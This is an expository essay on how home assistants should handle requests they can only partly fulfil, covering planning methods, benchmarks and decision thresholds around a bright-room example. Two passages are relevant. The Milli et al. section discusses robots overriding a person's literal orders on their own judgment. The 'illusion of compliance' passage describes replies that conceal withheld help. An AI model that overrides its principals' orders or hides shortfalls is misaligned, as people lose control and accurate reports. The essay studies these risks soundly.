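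The explanation seems to differ between models, judging by the error counts, which cover all 1,100 tasks. About 23 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's classified errors in DR were failed requests or replies that the evaluation software could not read, and another 13 percent contained an invalid empty value. In 18 percent, it acted when it should have asked. Gemini 3.1 Pro had only one unreadable or failed reply, so such format problems explain little of its improvement. It acted 32 times when it should have asked, and asked 33 times when it should have acted. GPT-5.4 asked unnecessarily 60 times and acted too early 25 times. To measure how much inspection contributes, the designers would have to keep the reply format fixed and vary only whether the model can look things up.

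Inspecting devices can also use up the tool calls an agent needs to do the job. In one task, the agent asked a question, and the user explained that a reception room should feel warm and welcoming, with changes to the lights, air conditioning and music. The agent understood the answer, found four lights and used six more tool calls to inspect devices. It had adjusted only one light when it reached its limit of ten calls, leaving most of the job undone.

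An agent can answer other questions itself by using cameras and microphones. In Jung and colleagues' OmniSmartHome episodes, 1,360 simulated and 272 acted, the wording of a request alone often doesn't identify the device. A person may point and say "Turn that off", complain about a humming noise, mention a light "on my right", or refer to "my room". The agent can follow the pointing arm, locate the sound or recognise the speaker instead of asking.

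The best model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, identified the right device in 95.3 percent of episodes in which the person named it. With sounds it scored 97.6 percent, slightly above the human score of 93.1. It did worse with pointing (76.4 percent, against 97.3 for people) and with references that depended on who was speaking (72.4 percent, against 91.7). Four of the models, when they misread a gesture, chose the device nearest the speaker's hand or body about half the time. Three of those four failed in over 70 percent of the "on my right" cases when the speaker faced the camera, which reverses left and right in the picture. Adding perception tools and learned guidance on when to use them raised the overall score of one weaker model, Gemma4, from 50.6 to 74.0 percent.

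An agent with a camera can skip some questions, but it should probably still ask which device a person is pointing at when two are close together. Seeing may not be enough in any case. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) found that agents answering questions about their surroundings often failed to notice that a question was ambiguous or incomplete. They relied more on the question's wording than on what they could see, and larger models and further training helped only superficially. In the bright room, a camera might pick up the lamp's reflection in the tablet, but it couldn't show whether the person would be satisfied at 700 lux, so the agent would still have to ask.

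### When no answer would help

Suppose the lamp is already off when the person complains. The assistant has nothing left to turn down, so if it asks whether the trouble is a reflection or the room as a whole, it will have to give the same reply to either answer. The question only delays the explanation and may suggest that help is on its way. The assistant could still ask whether the person can pull the blind, but that amounts to a refusal with a suggested next step.

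Before asking a question, an agent should go through the likely answers and work out what it would do after each one. If it would do the same thing every time, it should skip the question. With the lamp on, the answers call for different actions, since "it's the reflection" means switching the lamp off and "I want it properly dark" means explaining about the blind. Whether the difference is worth the interruption depends on how likely each answer is and how serious a mistake would be.

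D'Oro, Drooff and colleagues (2025), in *ADEPTS*, a framework from Meta for describing what agents should be able to do, propose a similar condition. Their agent should clarify the user's goal "whenever uncertainty could alter the outcome". They divide this ability into five tiers:

1. The agent can tell whether a task is possible for its type of body or software, and refuses if not.
2. It can tell whether the task is possible with the particular information and actions available to it.
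3. It notices when an instruction lacks necessary details.
4. It can hold a conversation until the goal is fully specified.
5. It can start work and ask along the way, when the need arises.

Both feasibility tiers come before any tier that involves asking. The tiers rank abilities rather than steps in a conversation, so D'Oro and colleagues don't require a feasibility check before every question. But the tiers are cumulative, so an agent doesn't count as good at asking until it can recognise what it can't do. The fifth tier also covers requests that become infeasible partway through. In one example, an agent booking a flight finds that the chosen airline's website is down and asks which other airline the user would accept. The question is worth asking because the answer could make the trip possible again.

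Even when a request is feasible, asking questions may help less than expected. Seo and colleagues tested this in SimuHome with complaints that the devices could resolve. They let the agent ask clarifying questions and also gave it corrective feedback after failures, but its success rate rose only from 44 percent to at most 54 percent. They concluded that richer interaction alone doesn't make up for weak reasoning.

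The result is of little use for judging infeasible requests, since the test included none, and it is weaker evidence against asking than it looks. The model tested was GPT-4.1, which is now old. When Seo and colleagues classified its failures on these complaints, 71 percent involved operating devices wrongly, for example by skipping a necessary step such as switching a device on first. Asking the user a question would not have prevented those errors. Only 11 percent of the failures came from misreading what the person wanted. With 50 complaints and a success rate of 44 percent, there were 28 failures, about three of which were misunderstandings. Clearing up all three would have raised the score to 50 percent.

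Timing also caused part of the low starting score. GPT-4.1 often told lights to change over two or three seconds, and the simulator checked the room before they had finished. When Seo and colleagues allowed a three-second delay, success rose to 62 percent, higher than with the questions and feedback.

A harder problem for asking first is that people can't always describe what they want in advance. In the Sasha lab study, one participant asked for a cooler tone from the reading lamp and got deep blue. She said that was too cool, so Sasha changed it to deep red. She said that was a little too red, and the next colour was "a little pink". She could judge each colour when she saw it, but asking her beforehand for the exact shade would probably not have helped much. The person in the bright room may also not know whether 700 lux would be tolerable until the lamp is off.

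## The case for doing the part that can be done

The assistant can switch the lamp off, which immediately lowers the light in the room from 950 lux to 700, and the person can tell by looking at the page whether that is enough. The assistant can add, "I've turned the lamp off. The rest of the light is coming through the window, and I can't move the blind." If 700 lux is still too bright, the person has lost very little, because they would have needed the blind moved anyway.

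People with a complaint usually prefer some improvement to none. When an agent does the part it can, its reply still contains the same explanation as a good refusal, and the person can answer it as they would a question. Partial help matters most to someone who is ill in bed and can't reach the blind, since the lamp may be the only light anyone can change for them just then.

Some evidence supports this preference. In *REX*, Lee, Praveena and Mutlu (2024) gave 162 people written stories about a household robot that couldn't do what its owner had asked. In one version of each story, the robot did nothing and explained nothing. In three others, it tried something else and explained itself in varying detail. People trusted the robot more and were more satisfied when it tried something, and some described even partial completion as helpful. One participant wrote that a robot that does nothing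 "makes the user feel disregarded".

But the idle robot was also silent, so participants were comparing action with silent failure. The explanations also made a large difference. The robot took the same action in the other three versions, but 47.5 percent of responses called that action appropriate when the robot named only the type of problem, compared with 76.5 percent when it gave reasons for both the problem and its choice. The study therefore supports acting and explaining over doing neither. It doesn't show whether people would prefer a partial action to a refusal with an equally good explanation.

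### Choosing the goals worth achieving

Planning software has traditionally treated a request as all or nothing. A classical planner searches for a sequence of actions that achieves every goal on its list. If no such sequence exists, it returns no plan.

Partial satisfaction planning drops this requirement. In the version that Benton, Do and Kambhampati (2008), in *Anytime Heuristic Search for Partial Satisfaction Planning*, describe, each goal $g$ has a value to the user, $u_g$, and each action $a$ has a cost, $c_a$. The planner looks for the plan $P$ with the greatest net benefit,

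$$\sum_{g \in G_P} u_g - \sum_{a \in P} c_a$$

where $G_P$ is the set of goals that $P$ achieves. Doing nothing is a valid plan with a net benefit of zero, so the planner acts only when it can do better than that.

In one example, a truck has three packages and four customers. The deliveries are worth 50, 100, 300 and 100, and each leg has a travel cost. The best route skips the customer worth 50 and serves the other three, earning 500 at a travel cost of 340. A planner required to make all four deliveries would fail because the truck has only three packages.

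Now suppose the person in the bright room says, "Darken the room and make it cooler." The assistant controls the lamp and an air conditioner that can bring the room from 27°C to 23°C. A classical planner finds no way to reach 300 lux, so it leaves the air conditioner off as well. Suppose a partial satisfaction planner uses these invented values: 10 for reaching 300 lux and 8 for reaching 23°C, with a penalty of 3 for running the air conditioner and 1 for switching the lamp off, since someone may have to switch it on again later. Cooling the room has a net benefit of 5. Switching off the lamp as well would reduce that to 4, because the room would still be at 700 lux, so the planner runs only the air conditioner.

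The planner has picked out the feasible half of the request, but it still treats the light as all or nothing. To give credit for a dimmer room, the designer has to split that goal into steps. For example, getting down to 700 lux could be worth 3, and getting from there to 300 could be worth the other 7.

| Plan | Value | Cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lamp off | 3 | 1 | 2 |
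| Air conditioner on | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Both | 11 | 4 | 7 |

The planner now does both. If this person would feel no relief at 700 lux, the 3 becomes 0 and the planner leaves the lamp alone, as a supporter of declining would want.

Tests for home assistants already include requests that can only be partly fulfilled. *HomeBench* (2025), the collection from which Masood and colleagues built their main test set, includes instructions that combine valid and invalid commands. Under a prompt reproduced in *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?* (2026), the model must output "error_input" for any device or attribute that doesn't exist, so it can return the valid commands and an error for the rest. This works for a missing air conditioner, but not for a lamp that can provide only about a third of the darkening, because the lamp is a valid device and triggers no error.

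Benton and colleagues warn that goals which are achievable separately may be impossible together, so an agent that chooses its goals before planning may choose a set it can't achieve. For example, someone might ask for a cooler, quieter room when the only way to cool it is a noisy air conditioner. The researchers' planner avoids this problem by weighing different sets of goals as it searches. Since every partial result counts as a valid plan, it can also keep the best plan found so far and return it when time runs out, which would suit an assistant that has to answer within a second or two.

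The values are the weak point, because the 3 for reaching 700 lux is as much a guess as the 300-lux target was, and the planner's choice depends on it. The planner in *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (2020) uses no overall score for optional goals because the paper assumes that users' preferences among them are hard to elicit and don't fit a single formula. A related approach, oversubscription planning, avoids weighing comfort against electricity. *Symbolic Search for Optimal Planning with Expressive Extensions* (2022) explains that this approach is meant for cases where costs and values aren't comparable. The user sets a budget, such as 50 cents of electricity, and the planner gets as much value as it can within that limit. This still requires an estimate of how much the user values each goal.

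### When nothing guarantees the result

The example so far assumes that only the assistant changes the light in the room. In practice, a cloud may pass or the person may pull the blind. No strategy can guarantee 300 lux, but some make it more likely that luck or the person's help will bring the room to that level.

Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin work this out in *Best-Effort Synthesis* (2021). They use the same kind of logic as Raman and Kress-Gazit, but their software returns the best strategy available when none guarantees success. A strategy here is a complete rule for what to do after any course of events. Let $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ be two strategies for the agent, and let $\tau$ stand for one way in which the surroundings might behave. Then $\sigma_1$ dominates $\sigma_2$ if

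$$\text{for every } \tau:\ \sigma_2 \text{ achieves the goal against } \tau \Rightarrow \sigma_1 \text{ achieves it against } \tau$$

The dominance is strict if $\sigma_1$ also succeeds against at least one $\tau$ that defeats $\sigma_2$. A best-effort strategy is one that no other strategy strictly dominates. An agent following any other strategy could switch to one that succeeds in all the same cases and at least one more.

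Suppose the goal is 300 lux or less and the blind, once down, cuts the daylight from 700 lux to 100.

| Assistant's strategy | Blind stays up | Person pulls the blind |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the lamp alone | 950 lux, fails | 350 lux, fails |
| Switch the lamp off now | 700 lux, fails | 100 lux, succeeds |
| Wait, and switch it off if the daylight drops | 950 lux, fails | 100 lux, succeeds |

Leaving the lamp on is strictly dominated because it fails even when the person helps. Switching it off now and doing so only once the daylight drops are both best-effort strategies, since they succeed in the same case. The person would prefer 700 lux now to waiting in 950 lux, but dominance depends only on whether the agent reaches the goal, so it doesn't account for this partial improvement. Dominance is a good argument against giving up, but the argument for immediate relief still depends on values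 like those in the planning example.

The main result of the paper, subtitled "Doing Your Best Is Not Harder Than Giving Up", is that computing such a strategy is no harder in the worst case than ordinary synthesis, which decides whether a guaranteed strategy exists and builds it if so. In the worst case, the time ordinary synthesis needs grows doubly exponentially with the length of the task description, roughly as $2^{2^n}$. The best known bound for the best-effort version previously had four exponentials, and Aminof and colleagues proved that two are enough.

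Their method solves two games on the same map of possible situations. In the first, the software assumes the surroundings will work against the agent and finds the situations from which the agent can still force success. In the second, it assumes the surroundings will cooperate and finds the situations from which success is at least possible. The finished strategy makes the forcing moves wherever they exist and the cooperative moves elsewhere. A best-effort strategy always exists, and if a guarantee is possible, every best-effort strategy provides it. The agent can therefore compute its best effort without first checking whether the task is achievable. It can also take advantage of help that arrives later. Once the blind is down, the assistant can force success and makes the moves that do so.

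*LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis in Nondeterministic Planning Domains* (2023) reports that, in tests on planning problems, computing best-effort plans took only slightly longer than computing guaranteed plans. Equal difficulty in the worst case does not by itself imply similar running times.

The agent also needs some assumptions about its surroundings, and Aminof and colleagues show how these can go wrong. In their example, the Star Wars droid C-3PO has to load boxes at a space port. The port will dismantle him if he stops while boxes are waiting, or if any are left when the ship departs. He will be rescued two steps after he sees Luke Skywalker. He can't guarantee his survival, but his best effort is clearly to keep loading. If a designer instead writes the goal as "if the port follows its rules, then I survive", the software can choose a strategy in which he loads nothing. That strategy does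 well only against a port that breaks its own rules, and under the real rules it gets him dismantled. The designer should therefore use the assumptions to limit which surroundings the software considers, and keep them out of the goal.

Some roboticists think that best effort relies too much on luck. In *Admissibility Over Winning*, Muvvala and Lahijanian (2024) consider a robot that has to move a box while a person nearby can always interfere. They want the robot to guarantee the task if possible. If it can't, it should keep success possible and avoid any move that could make the task fail for good. Only if it can't do that either should it gamble that the person won't always make the worst move. The danger increases when a strategy is also judged on how much effort it takes. In an experiment in *Beyond Winning Strategies* (2024), a robot arm had a way to finish that was certain to work but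 took more effort. Under an undominated strategy, it instead took an easier way that needed the person's cooperation, even though this put a box where the person could force the robot to break its instructions.

### Turning a failure into a request for help

The assistant can ask the person to pull the blind instead of waiting for them to do it, but it first has to work out that the blind is what matters.

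*Coming Up with Good Excuses* (Göbelbecker, Keller and colleagues, 2010) describes a household robot told to tidy the kitchen table while the kitchen door is locked. Its planner can't find a plan. The paper defines an "excuse" as a small change to the starting situation that would let the planner find one, in this case an unlocked door. It rules out changes to any fact that could itself make the goal true, so "the table was already tidy" doesn't count as an excuse. Likewise, if the goal were to light a room to 300 lux, "the room was already at 300 lux" wouldn't count.

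Most failures have several possible excuses, so Göbelbecker and colleagues rank them. Suppose a robot wants to enter a locked room, and the key is in a second locked room. They reject an excuse that changes more than it needs to, such as unlocking the door and also moving the key, because unlocking the door would be enough. But saying that the key is out of reach is more informative than saying that the door is locked, because the robot could unlock the door itself if it had the key. The designer assigns a weight to each changed fact, and the best of the remaining excuses is the one with the lowest total weight.

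An ordinary planner can do the search. The designer adds pretend actions, such as "the blind comes down", which the planner may use only before its first real action. Each pretend action carries a much larger penalty than the real actions, so a planner that minimises the total penalty uses as few as it can. The pretend actions in the finished plan are the excuse, and the real actions are the agent's share of the work.

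In the bright room, the planner would start with the pretend action of lowering the blind, which leaves 100 lux of daylight and 250 from the lamp. It would then dim the lamp to level 101, bringing the total to about 299 lux. The assistant can then tell the person, "If you draw the blind, I can do the rest." It should say this only if it has arranged to check the light again.

If the designer limits how many new objects an excuse may introduce, finding an excuse is no harder than planning in the worst case. To test the method, Göbelbecker and colleagues deleted facts from standard planning problems until they became unsolvable. A fast search that didn't have to find the optimal excuse usually finished within seconds, although some large warehouse problems took minutes or exceeded the 30-minute limit.

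The method can suggest only changes that the model of the home includes. A planner using SimuHome's light equation, which leaves out window coverings, would never suggest lowering the blind. The effort assigned to each change also needs to fit the person, since lowering the blind is easy for someone who can walk to the window but may be the hardest change on the list for someone ill in bed.

Someone who favors declining could use the same calculation to write a better refusal. The two sides would then disagree only about whether the assistant should switch the lamp off while it waits for help.

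### When part of the result is worth less than nothing

In the lamp example, the agent should probably do the part it can. But several things make that example easy, and without them, doing only part of a request can leave the person worse off.

Doing part of a request helps only if the partial result is worth having. Someone who wants a dark room to handle photographic film gains nothing from 700 lux, since any light ruins the film. Compound requests can have the same problem, as when someone asks the assistant to start the projector and darken the room, but a projector running in full sun is no use to them. The net-benefit formula values each goal independently, so it doesn't account for this dependence. In separate work, Benton and colleagues address goals whose values depend on each other.

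The person should also be able to undo the action easily, such as by switching a lamp back on. In a second study, Lee and colleagues had 24 people interact with a robot that took some risk when it tried to work round a problem. When it tidied a room but sorted the children's toys wrongly, people still found it helpful because most of the work was done. When it tried to get through a door that was beyond its abilities and spilled the groceries, they wished it had stopped at the door and called for help. One participant pointed out that she would now have to clean up, reorder and pay again.

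Side effects can outweigh the benefit too. Switching off the lamp may leave someone else in the room without enough light to work. Side effects are harder to judge when they concern safety, and most participants in the safety group wanted the robot to stop and tell them before trying anything else.

Finally, a partial action can hide the shortfall. If the lamp goes off without a word, the person may assume that the assistant is still working on the problem or considers it solved. People may even reward such concealment. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 people rate chatbot replies to potentially harmful requests. Replies that gave general information but left out the useful details drew less than half the negative reaction of a flat refusal. By design, those replies didn't disclose that anything had been held back, an effect the paper calls an "illusion of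 compliance". The chatbot was withholding details it could have given, so the result transfers poorly to an assistant that can't block the sun. Still, a designer who optimises only for pleasant reactions could end up with an assistant that switches off the lamp and doesn't mention the window.

### Partial and substitute actions

Switching off the lamp does part of what the person asked for, because it makes the room darker. Raising the brightness of their tablet would make the screen easier to read but wouldn't darken the room. That would be a substitute action, which achieves a different but related result. Another example is an assistant that lights the hall for a guest because it can't open the door.

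To offer a substitute, the agent has to guess why the person wanted the original result and then assume that another result will serve the same purpose. Most of the robot's actions in Lee and colleagues' stories were substitutes, and people's opinions of them varied widely. When the kitchen counter was unavailable and the robot put the groceries on the kitchen table, only 11 percent found this inappropriate. When it couldn't walk the dogs and opened the back door to let them play outside, 65 percent found it inappropriate, mostly because the dogs might escape and the house was left open. When it couldn't reach the garden to pick flowers for the dining room, it took some from the living-room vase. About 52 percent objected, and one participant said she would now have to pick more flowers for the living room.

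Putting the groceries on the table worked because they were in the kitchen, off the floor and within reach, which was probably all the person cared about. Opening the door gave the dogs fresh air but not a supervised walk. An agent can't always tell these cases apart, so it makes sense to have a stricter rule for substitutes. The agent can carry out a harmless partial action and report it, but it should propose any substitute and wait for an answer before acting.

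*Scope services when in doubt*, one of Microsoft's guidelines for designing AI systems, similarly recommends that a system unsure of a user's goals either ask or "gracefully degrade" its service, which means doing less. In its example, an assistant can't tell which of two people called Bill the user wants to phone, and asking is less trouble than calling the wrong one. The guideline also suggests learning users' preferences in advance and having fallback strategies.

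The guideline is about not knowing what the user wants. The assistant in the bright room also lacks the means to provide it, but the guideline still helps with the choice of action. The assistant doesn't know whether the person would settle for 700 lux, and switching off the lamp is a modest step that fits most of the likely answers. If the assistant has guessed wrong, the person can say "put it back on", which is easier than undoing a phone call to the wrong Bill.

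## How the choice turns on likelihoods and costs

Switching off the wrong lamp is easier to fix than phoning the wrong Bill, and most of the arguments so far depend on comparisons like this. Supporters of declining, asking and partial action could all agree to choose the response with the best average result. They would still disagree about how likely each meaning of the request is, how much harm a wrong action does, how much a question inconveniences the person, and what the person can do once informed.

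### Horvitz's thresholds

Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) worked out this rule for LookOut, an add-on to Microsoft's email program Outlook. LookOut read each message the user opened and estimated how likely the user was to want to schedule something. It then opened the calendar, asked the user, or did nothing.

Let $p$ be the probability that the user has the goal $G$, and let $u$ be the value of each outcome on a scale from 0 to 1. Acting ($A$) and not acting ($\neg A$) have the expected values

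$$EU(A) = p\,u(A,G) + (1-p)\,u(A,\neg G)$$

$$EU(\neg A) = p\,u(\neg A,G) + (1-p)\,u(\neg A,\neg G)$$

Setting the two equal and solving for $p$ gives the threshold above which the program should act:

$$p^* = \frac{u(\neg A,\neg G)-u(A,\neg G)}{[u(\neg A,\neg G)-u(A,\neg G)]+[u(A,G)-u(\neg A,G)]}$$

The top line is the harm done by an unwanted action. The bottom line adds the benefit of a wanted one. Horvitz then treats a question as another possible action, with its own pair of values. Here are some invented values for LookOut:

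| | User wants to schedule | User doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Open the calendar | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 0.8 |

If the program could only act or wait, it should act when the probability is above 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.2. If it can also ask, the same calculation for each neighbouring pair of rows shows that it should do nothing below 0.125, ask between 0.125 and 0.5, and act above 0.5.

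The thresholds depend on the circumstances. Horvitz points out that an unwanted calendar does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else. If that lowers its value from 0.6 to 0.3, the program should open the calendar without asking only when the probability that the user wants it reaches 0.8. If instead users find questions more annoying than the table assumes, so that both values for asking fall by 0.1, asking is never the best choice.

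LookOut let users set either the values or the thresholds. Even a threshold picked by feel implies something about the costs. The program could also do less when it was unsure. If it couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it showed the whole week and let the user choose.

Opening a calendar always works, but switching off a lamp at noon may not darken the room. This difference affects $u(A,G)$. Suppose the same table described a lamp, with $G$ as the wish for a properly dark room. At dusk, switching off the lamp can achieve that, and acting is worth 1.0. At noon, acting might be worth only 0.3, barely more than the 0.2 for doing nothing, and the threshold for acting rises from 0.2 to 0.67. This is much of the case for declining. But a good refusal is useful because the agent tells the person what it has found out, and Horvitz's three options don't include that.

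### A goal that only the person knows

A later framework makes room for that kind of reply. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a game between a human and a robot, a type of problem that researchers now call an assistance game. Both players receive the same reward,

$$R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$$

where $s$ is the state of the world, $a^H$ and $a^R$ are the human's and the robot's actions, and $\theta$ stands for what the human wants. Only the human knows $\theta$. The robot starts with a probability for each possible $\theta$ and revises these as it watches what the human does. Since it earns exactly what the human earns, it has a reason to find out what the human wants, and the human has a reason to teach it. Speaking, asking and demonstrating are all moves in the game, and a player should make them when they raise the shared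 reward.

In one of their examples, a person makes two office items, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.52, so the person very slightly prefers paperclips. If they considered only their own two items, they would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that initially considered every value of $\theta$ equally likely would then conclude that the person prefers paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If the person instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, they can signal that they have almost no preference, and a robot that understands the signal will make 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.04 on their own items but gains 3.2 on the robot's.

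In that example, the person has the information and the robot has the capacity to produce. In the bright room these roles are partly reversed, because the agent may know where the light is coming from while the person can reach the blind. The reward depends on both players' actions, so a sentence that leads the person to lower the blind is worth as much as lowering it by motor, less the person's effort. The agent can get the room down to 700 lux alone, or to 100 with the person's help. The pair can therefore fulfil some requests that the agent can't fulfil alone, provided that the agent tells the person what would help.

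However, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that both players can see the current state of the world, which would make a report pointless because the person would already know everything in it. A report is more useful when the person knows less. To represent the bright room, a designer has to add facts that the person may not know, such as how much of the light comes from the lamp or that the assistant can't control the blind.

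*AvE* (2020) proposes helping people by increasing their ability to control their surroundings, without first inferring their goal. It argues that a goal is difficult to infer when there are many possible goals or nobody can list them. Telling someone what each device in the room can and can't do is a modest form of this help, and it is useful whether the sun or the lamp is bothering them.

Assistance games also let an agent act before it has asked everything. Rohin Shah and colleagues argued in 2020 that an agent should learn what a person wants while it acts, not in a separate stage. On the podcast TalkRL, Shah gave the example of a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice while she is at the office. It doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry, but the crust is the same for all three. The robot can make the crust, wait until she comes home, ask about the filling and finish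 the pie. Shah added that such a robot would ask only what its plans require, while one that tried to learn all of Alice's preferences first might ask irrelevant questions, such as where she would hide if Martians landed.

If nobody else needs the lamp, switching it off is like making the crust. It helps with the lamp's reflection and is a step towards a darker room.

### The bright room in figures

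Suppose, for illustration, that the lamp is the trouble with probability 0.4 and daylight with probability 0.6. If the lamp is the trouble, switching it off is worth 10. If daylight is the trouble, switching off the lamp is worth 2. If the person instead hears the explanation and draws the blind, that is worth 8 rather than 10, because they have to get up. A report subtracts 0.5 because it takes some attention, and a question subtracts 1 because the person also has to answer it.

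| Response | Sum | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off the lamp silently | 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2 | 5.2 |
| Decline and explain | 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 8 − 0.5 | 4.3 |
| Switch off the lamp and report | 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 8 − 0.5 | 8.3 |
| Ask first | 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (8 − 0.5) − 1 | 7.5 |

The agent that asks first needs to report only if the person says daylight is the problem, so the 0.5 appears inside the brackets. In the third row, the 8 for the blind replaces the 2 for the lamp.

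Acting and reporting wins here because it gets nearly everything that a question would get, without the question. But the sum assumes that a needless switch-off does no harm. Let $c$ be the cost of switching off the lamp when daylight was the trouble, for instance because someone else was sewing by it. Acting and reporting is then worth $8.3 - 0.6c$. Asking is still worth 7.5, since the agent touches the lamp only when the person wants it off. The two are equal when

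$$c = \frac{8.3-7.5}{0.6} \approx 1.33$$

and above that the agent should ask first. The more likely the lamp is to be the trouble, the more a mistake has to cost before asking pays. At a probability of 0.8 the figure is 3.

Declining can also be the best choice. If the probability that the lamp is the problem is only 0.05, and switching it off needlessly lowers the outcome's value by 1, then declining with an explanation is worth 7.1, acting and reporting 6.65, and asking about 6.6. Each of the three views is therefore right for some rooms.

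The 4.3 for declining is also too low, because it is based on the assumption that a person whose trouble is the lamp will hear "I only control the lamp" and say nothing. Most people would reply, "Then turn it off." If we subtract 1 for having to reply, the outcome is worth 9 instead of 0, and the value of declining rises to 7.9, which is better than asking first and close to acting and reporting. The 5.2 for silence is also too low if the person would have thought of the blind unprompted. On these figures, a report is worth giving unless the chance that they would have thought of it is above about 86 percent.

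For someone ill in bed who can't reach the blind, the 8 no longer applies. Switching off the lamp silently is still worth 5.2, but adding a report reduces this to 4.7, because the report subtracts 0.5 and the person can't draw the blind in response. Few people would want an assistant to keep quiet for that reason. The person may want to know why the room is still bright, or may ask someone else to draw the blind. The table gives no value to either, so a rule based on it would ignore both.

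### Letting the person correct a guess

If an agent wrongly guesses that the lamp is the problem and switches it off, the person can say, "No, it's the sun." The agent learns as much from that correction as it would have from asking a question, and the person has to correct it only when the guess is wrong.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, build this into a system called REVOIR. A language model lists several things the user may have meant and weighs them by how well they fit the conversation. The system then simulates the user's answer to a possible question and, where the user can object afterwards, their correction to a possible action. It compares two totals:

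- Asking is worth the expected value of acting on the answer, minus the cost of the question and the answer.
- Acting is worth its immediate expected value plus whatever the agent could gain by acting again after a correction, minus the cost of the correction.

REVOIR asks a question only if the first total is higher. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested it on ambiguous factual questions, with and without the chance for users to correct an answer. In a comparison using one small language model, allowing corrections lowered the total number of questions and corrections for REVOIR but raised it for the other methods. Giving ordinary reasoning models more time to think didn't make them better at deciding whether to ask. They generally asked fewer questions and seemed to use the extra time to compose an answer.

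On household cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 percent of the preferences when it had examples from other users to learn from. A model trained specifically to ask useful questions satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. Without the examples, REVOIR satisfied about 50 percent, roughly the same as an agent that always asked, but it asked only one-eleventh as many questions.

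The users in these tests were simulated, and REVOIR looks only one exchange ahead. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also assume that the user leaves all physical actions to the agent. This assumption removes the blind from the calculation, along with the 8 that makes up most of a report's value.

Acting first also suits people who don't yet know what they want, like the participant choosing a lamp colour in the Sasha study. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot helping a person who is still learning which of several options gives the highest reward. Methods that infer settled preferences from the person's choices can fail in such cases.

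### When the figures or the list are wrong

Nobody knows that the probability that the lamp is the problem is exactly 0.4, and the person would struggle to say whether a drawn blind is worth 8 or 6. But some conclusions hold even when these figures are badly wrong. If switching the lamp off needlessly does no harm, acting and reporting is better than asking first, however likely it is that the lamp is the problem. Reporting is better than silence unless that probability is above about 92 percent. A designer may therefore need only rough estimates of most of the figures, but has to know whether a wrong action would do almost no harm or a lot, and whether the person can use the information.

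An error in the list of meanings is harder to detect. If the agent considers only the lamp and the daylight, its probabilities will add up to 1 even when the person is squinting at a white menu on the television. Suppose the true probabilities are 0.3 for the lamp, 0.5 for daylight and 0.2 for the television, and that dimming the television is worth 6. If the person doesn't mention the television, acting and reporting is now worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 8 − 0.5 = 6.5. An open question such as "What's too bright?" is worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 7.5 + 0.2 × 6 − 1 = 6.95. Asking is now the better choice, but the agent can't tell this from its own list. A question limited to that list, such as "Is it the lamp or the window?", might not bring up the television.

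The obvious remedy is to list more possible goals, but calculating with a longer list soon becomes impractical. Shah said on TalkRL that the ideal agent would have to keep a probability for every wish Alice might have and update all of them as it watched her. Most early experiments avoided the problem by allowing about ten possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for much larger games, and its environment has about $10^{400}$ possible goals. The method makes the calculation more manageable, but a designer still has to decide what kinds of goal to include. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) warns that even a slightly wrong description of what people want can make an assistant directly harmful.

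Repeated questions also wear out a person's patience. An assistant that asks one a day may be welcome, but people will soon stop using one that asks about every lamp. REVOIR, in the factual-question test, bases the cost of each message on its length, so the tenth short question costs no more than the first. *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026) counts the effort of judging each proposal, which is closer to the problem but doesn't establish how quickly patience runs out. That rate matters because the options have similar scores. If a needless switch-off costs 2 and a question costs 1, asking first scores 7.5 and acting and reporting scores 7.1. Once the evening's third question costs 1.5, asking drops to 7.0 and the agent should go back to acting and reporting. But an answer such as "I don't mind the sun, only reflections" may save questions for months, so a designer should spread the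 question's cost over all the occasions on which the answer helps.

### Departing from the literal order

The agent may be tempted to rely on its own estimate of what the person wants even when they have given a clear order. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, examine when this helps. In their model, a person repeatedly orders a robot to do something, and the robot decides whether to comply. The person usually picks a good action but sometimes makes a mistake, and worse actions are less likely:

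$$P(\text{order } o) \propto e^{Q(s,o;\theta)/\beta}$$

Here $Q$ is the value of the ordered action to the person, and a larger $\beta$ means more mistakes. The robot estimates $\theta$ from all the orders so far, then takes the action that looks best under that estimate.

Suppose someone has asked for the reading lamp at about 40 percent on twenty evenings and tonight says "4 percent". They have probably misspoken, and a robot that sets the lamp to 40 percent will usually please them more than one that obeys. Milli and colleagues proved that, with a correct model of the person, the best such robot does at least as well on average as one that always obeys. If the person ever makes mistakes, it does strictly better, but only by sometimes disobeying.

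The result depends on the robot's model being correct. Suppose the robot considers only brightness and electricity, and the person orders the lamp on at noon, when the room is at 700 lux. The order makes no sense under the robot's model, so the robot treats it as a mistake and leaves the lamp off. But the person is about to join a video call and wants light on their face. In simulations, Milli and colleagues found that a robot whose model left out things the person cared about disobeyed more than it should, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. Including irrelevant considerations did much less harm. It made the robot more obedient than necessary, but the robot still did better than one that always obeyed.

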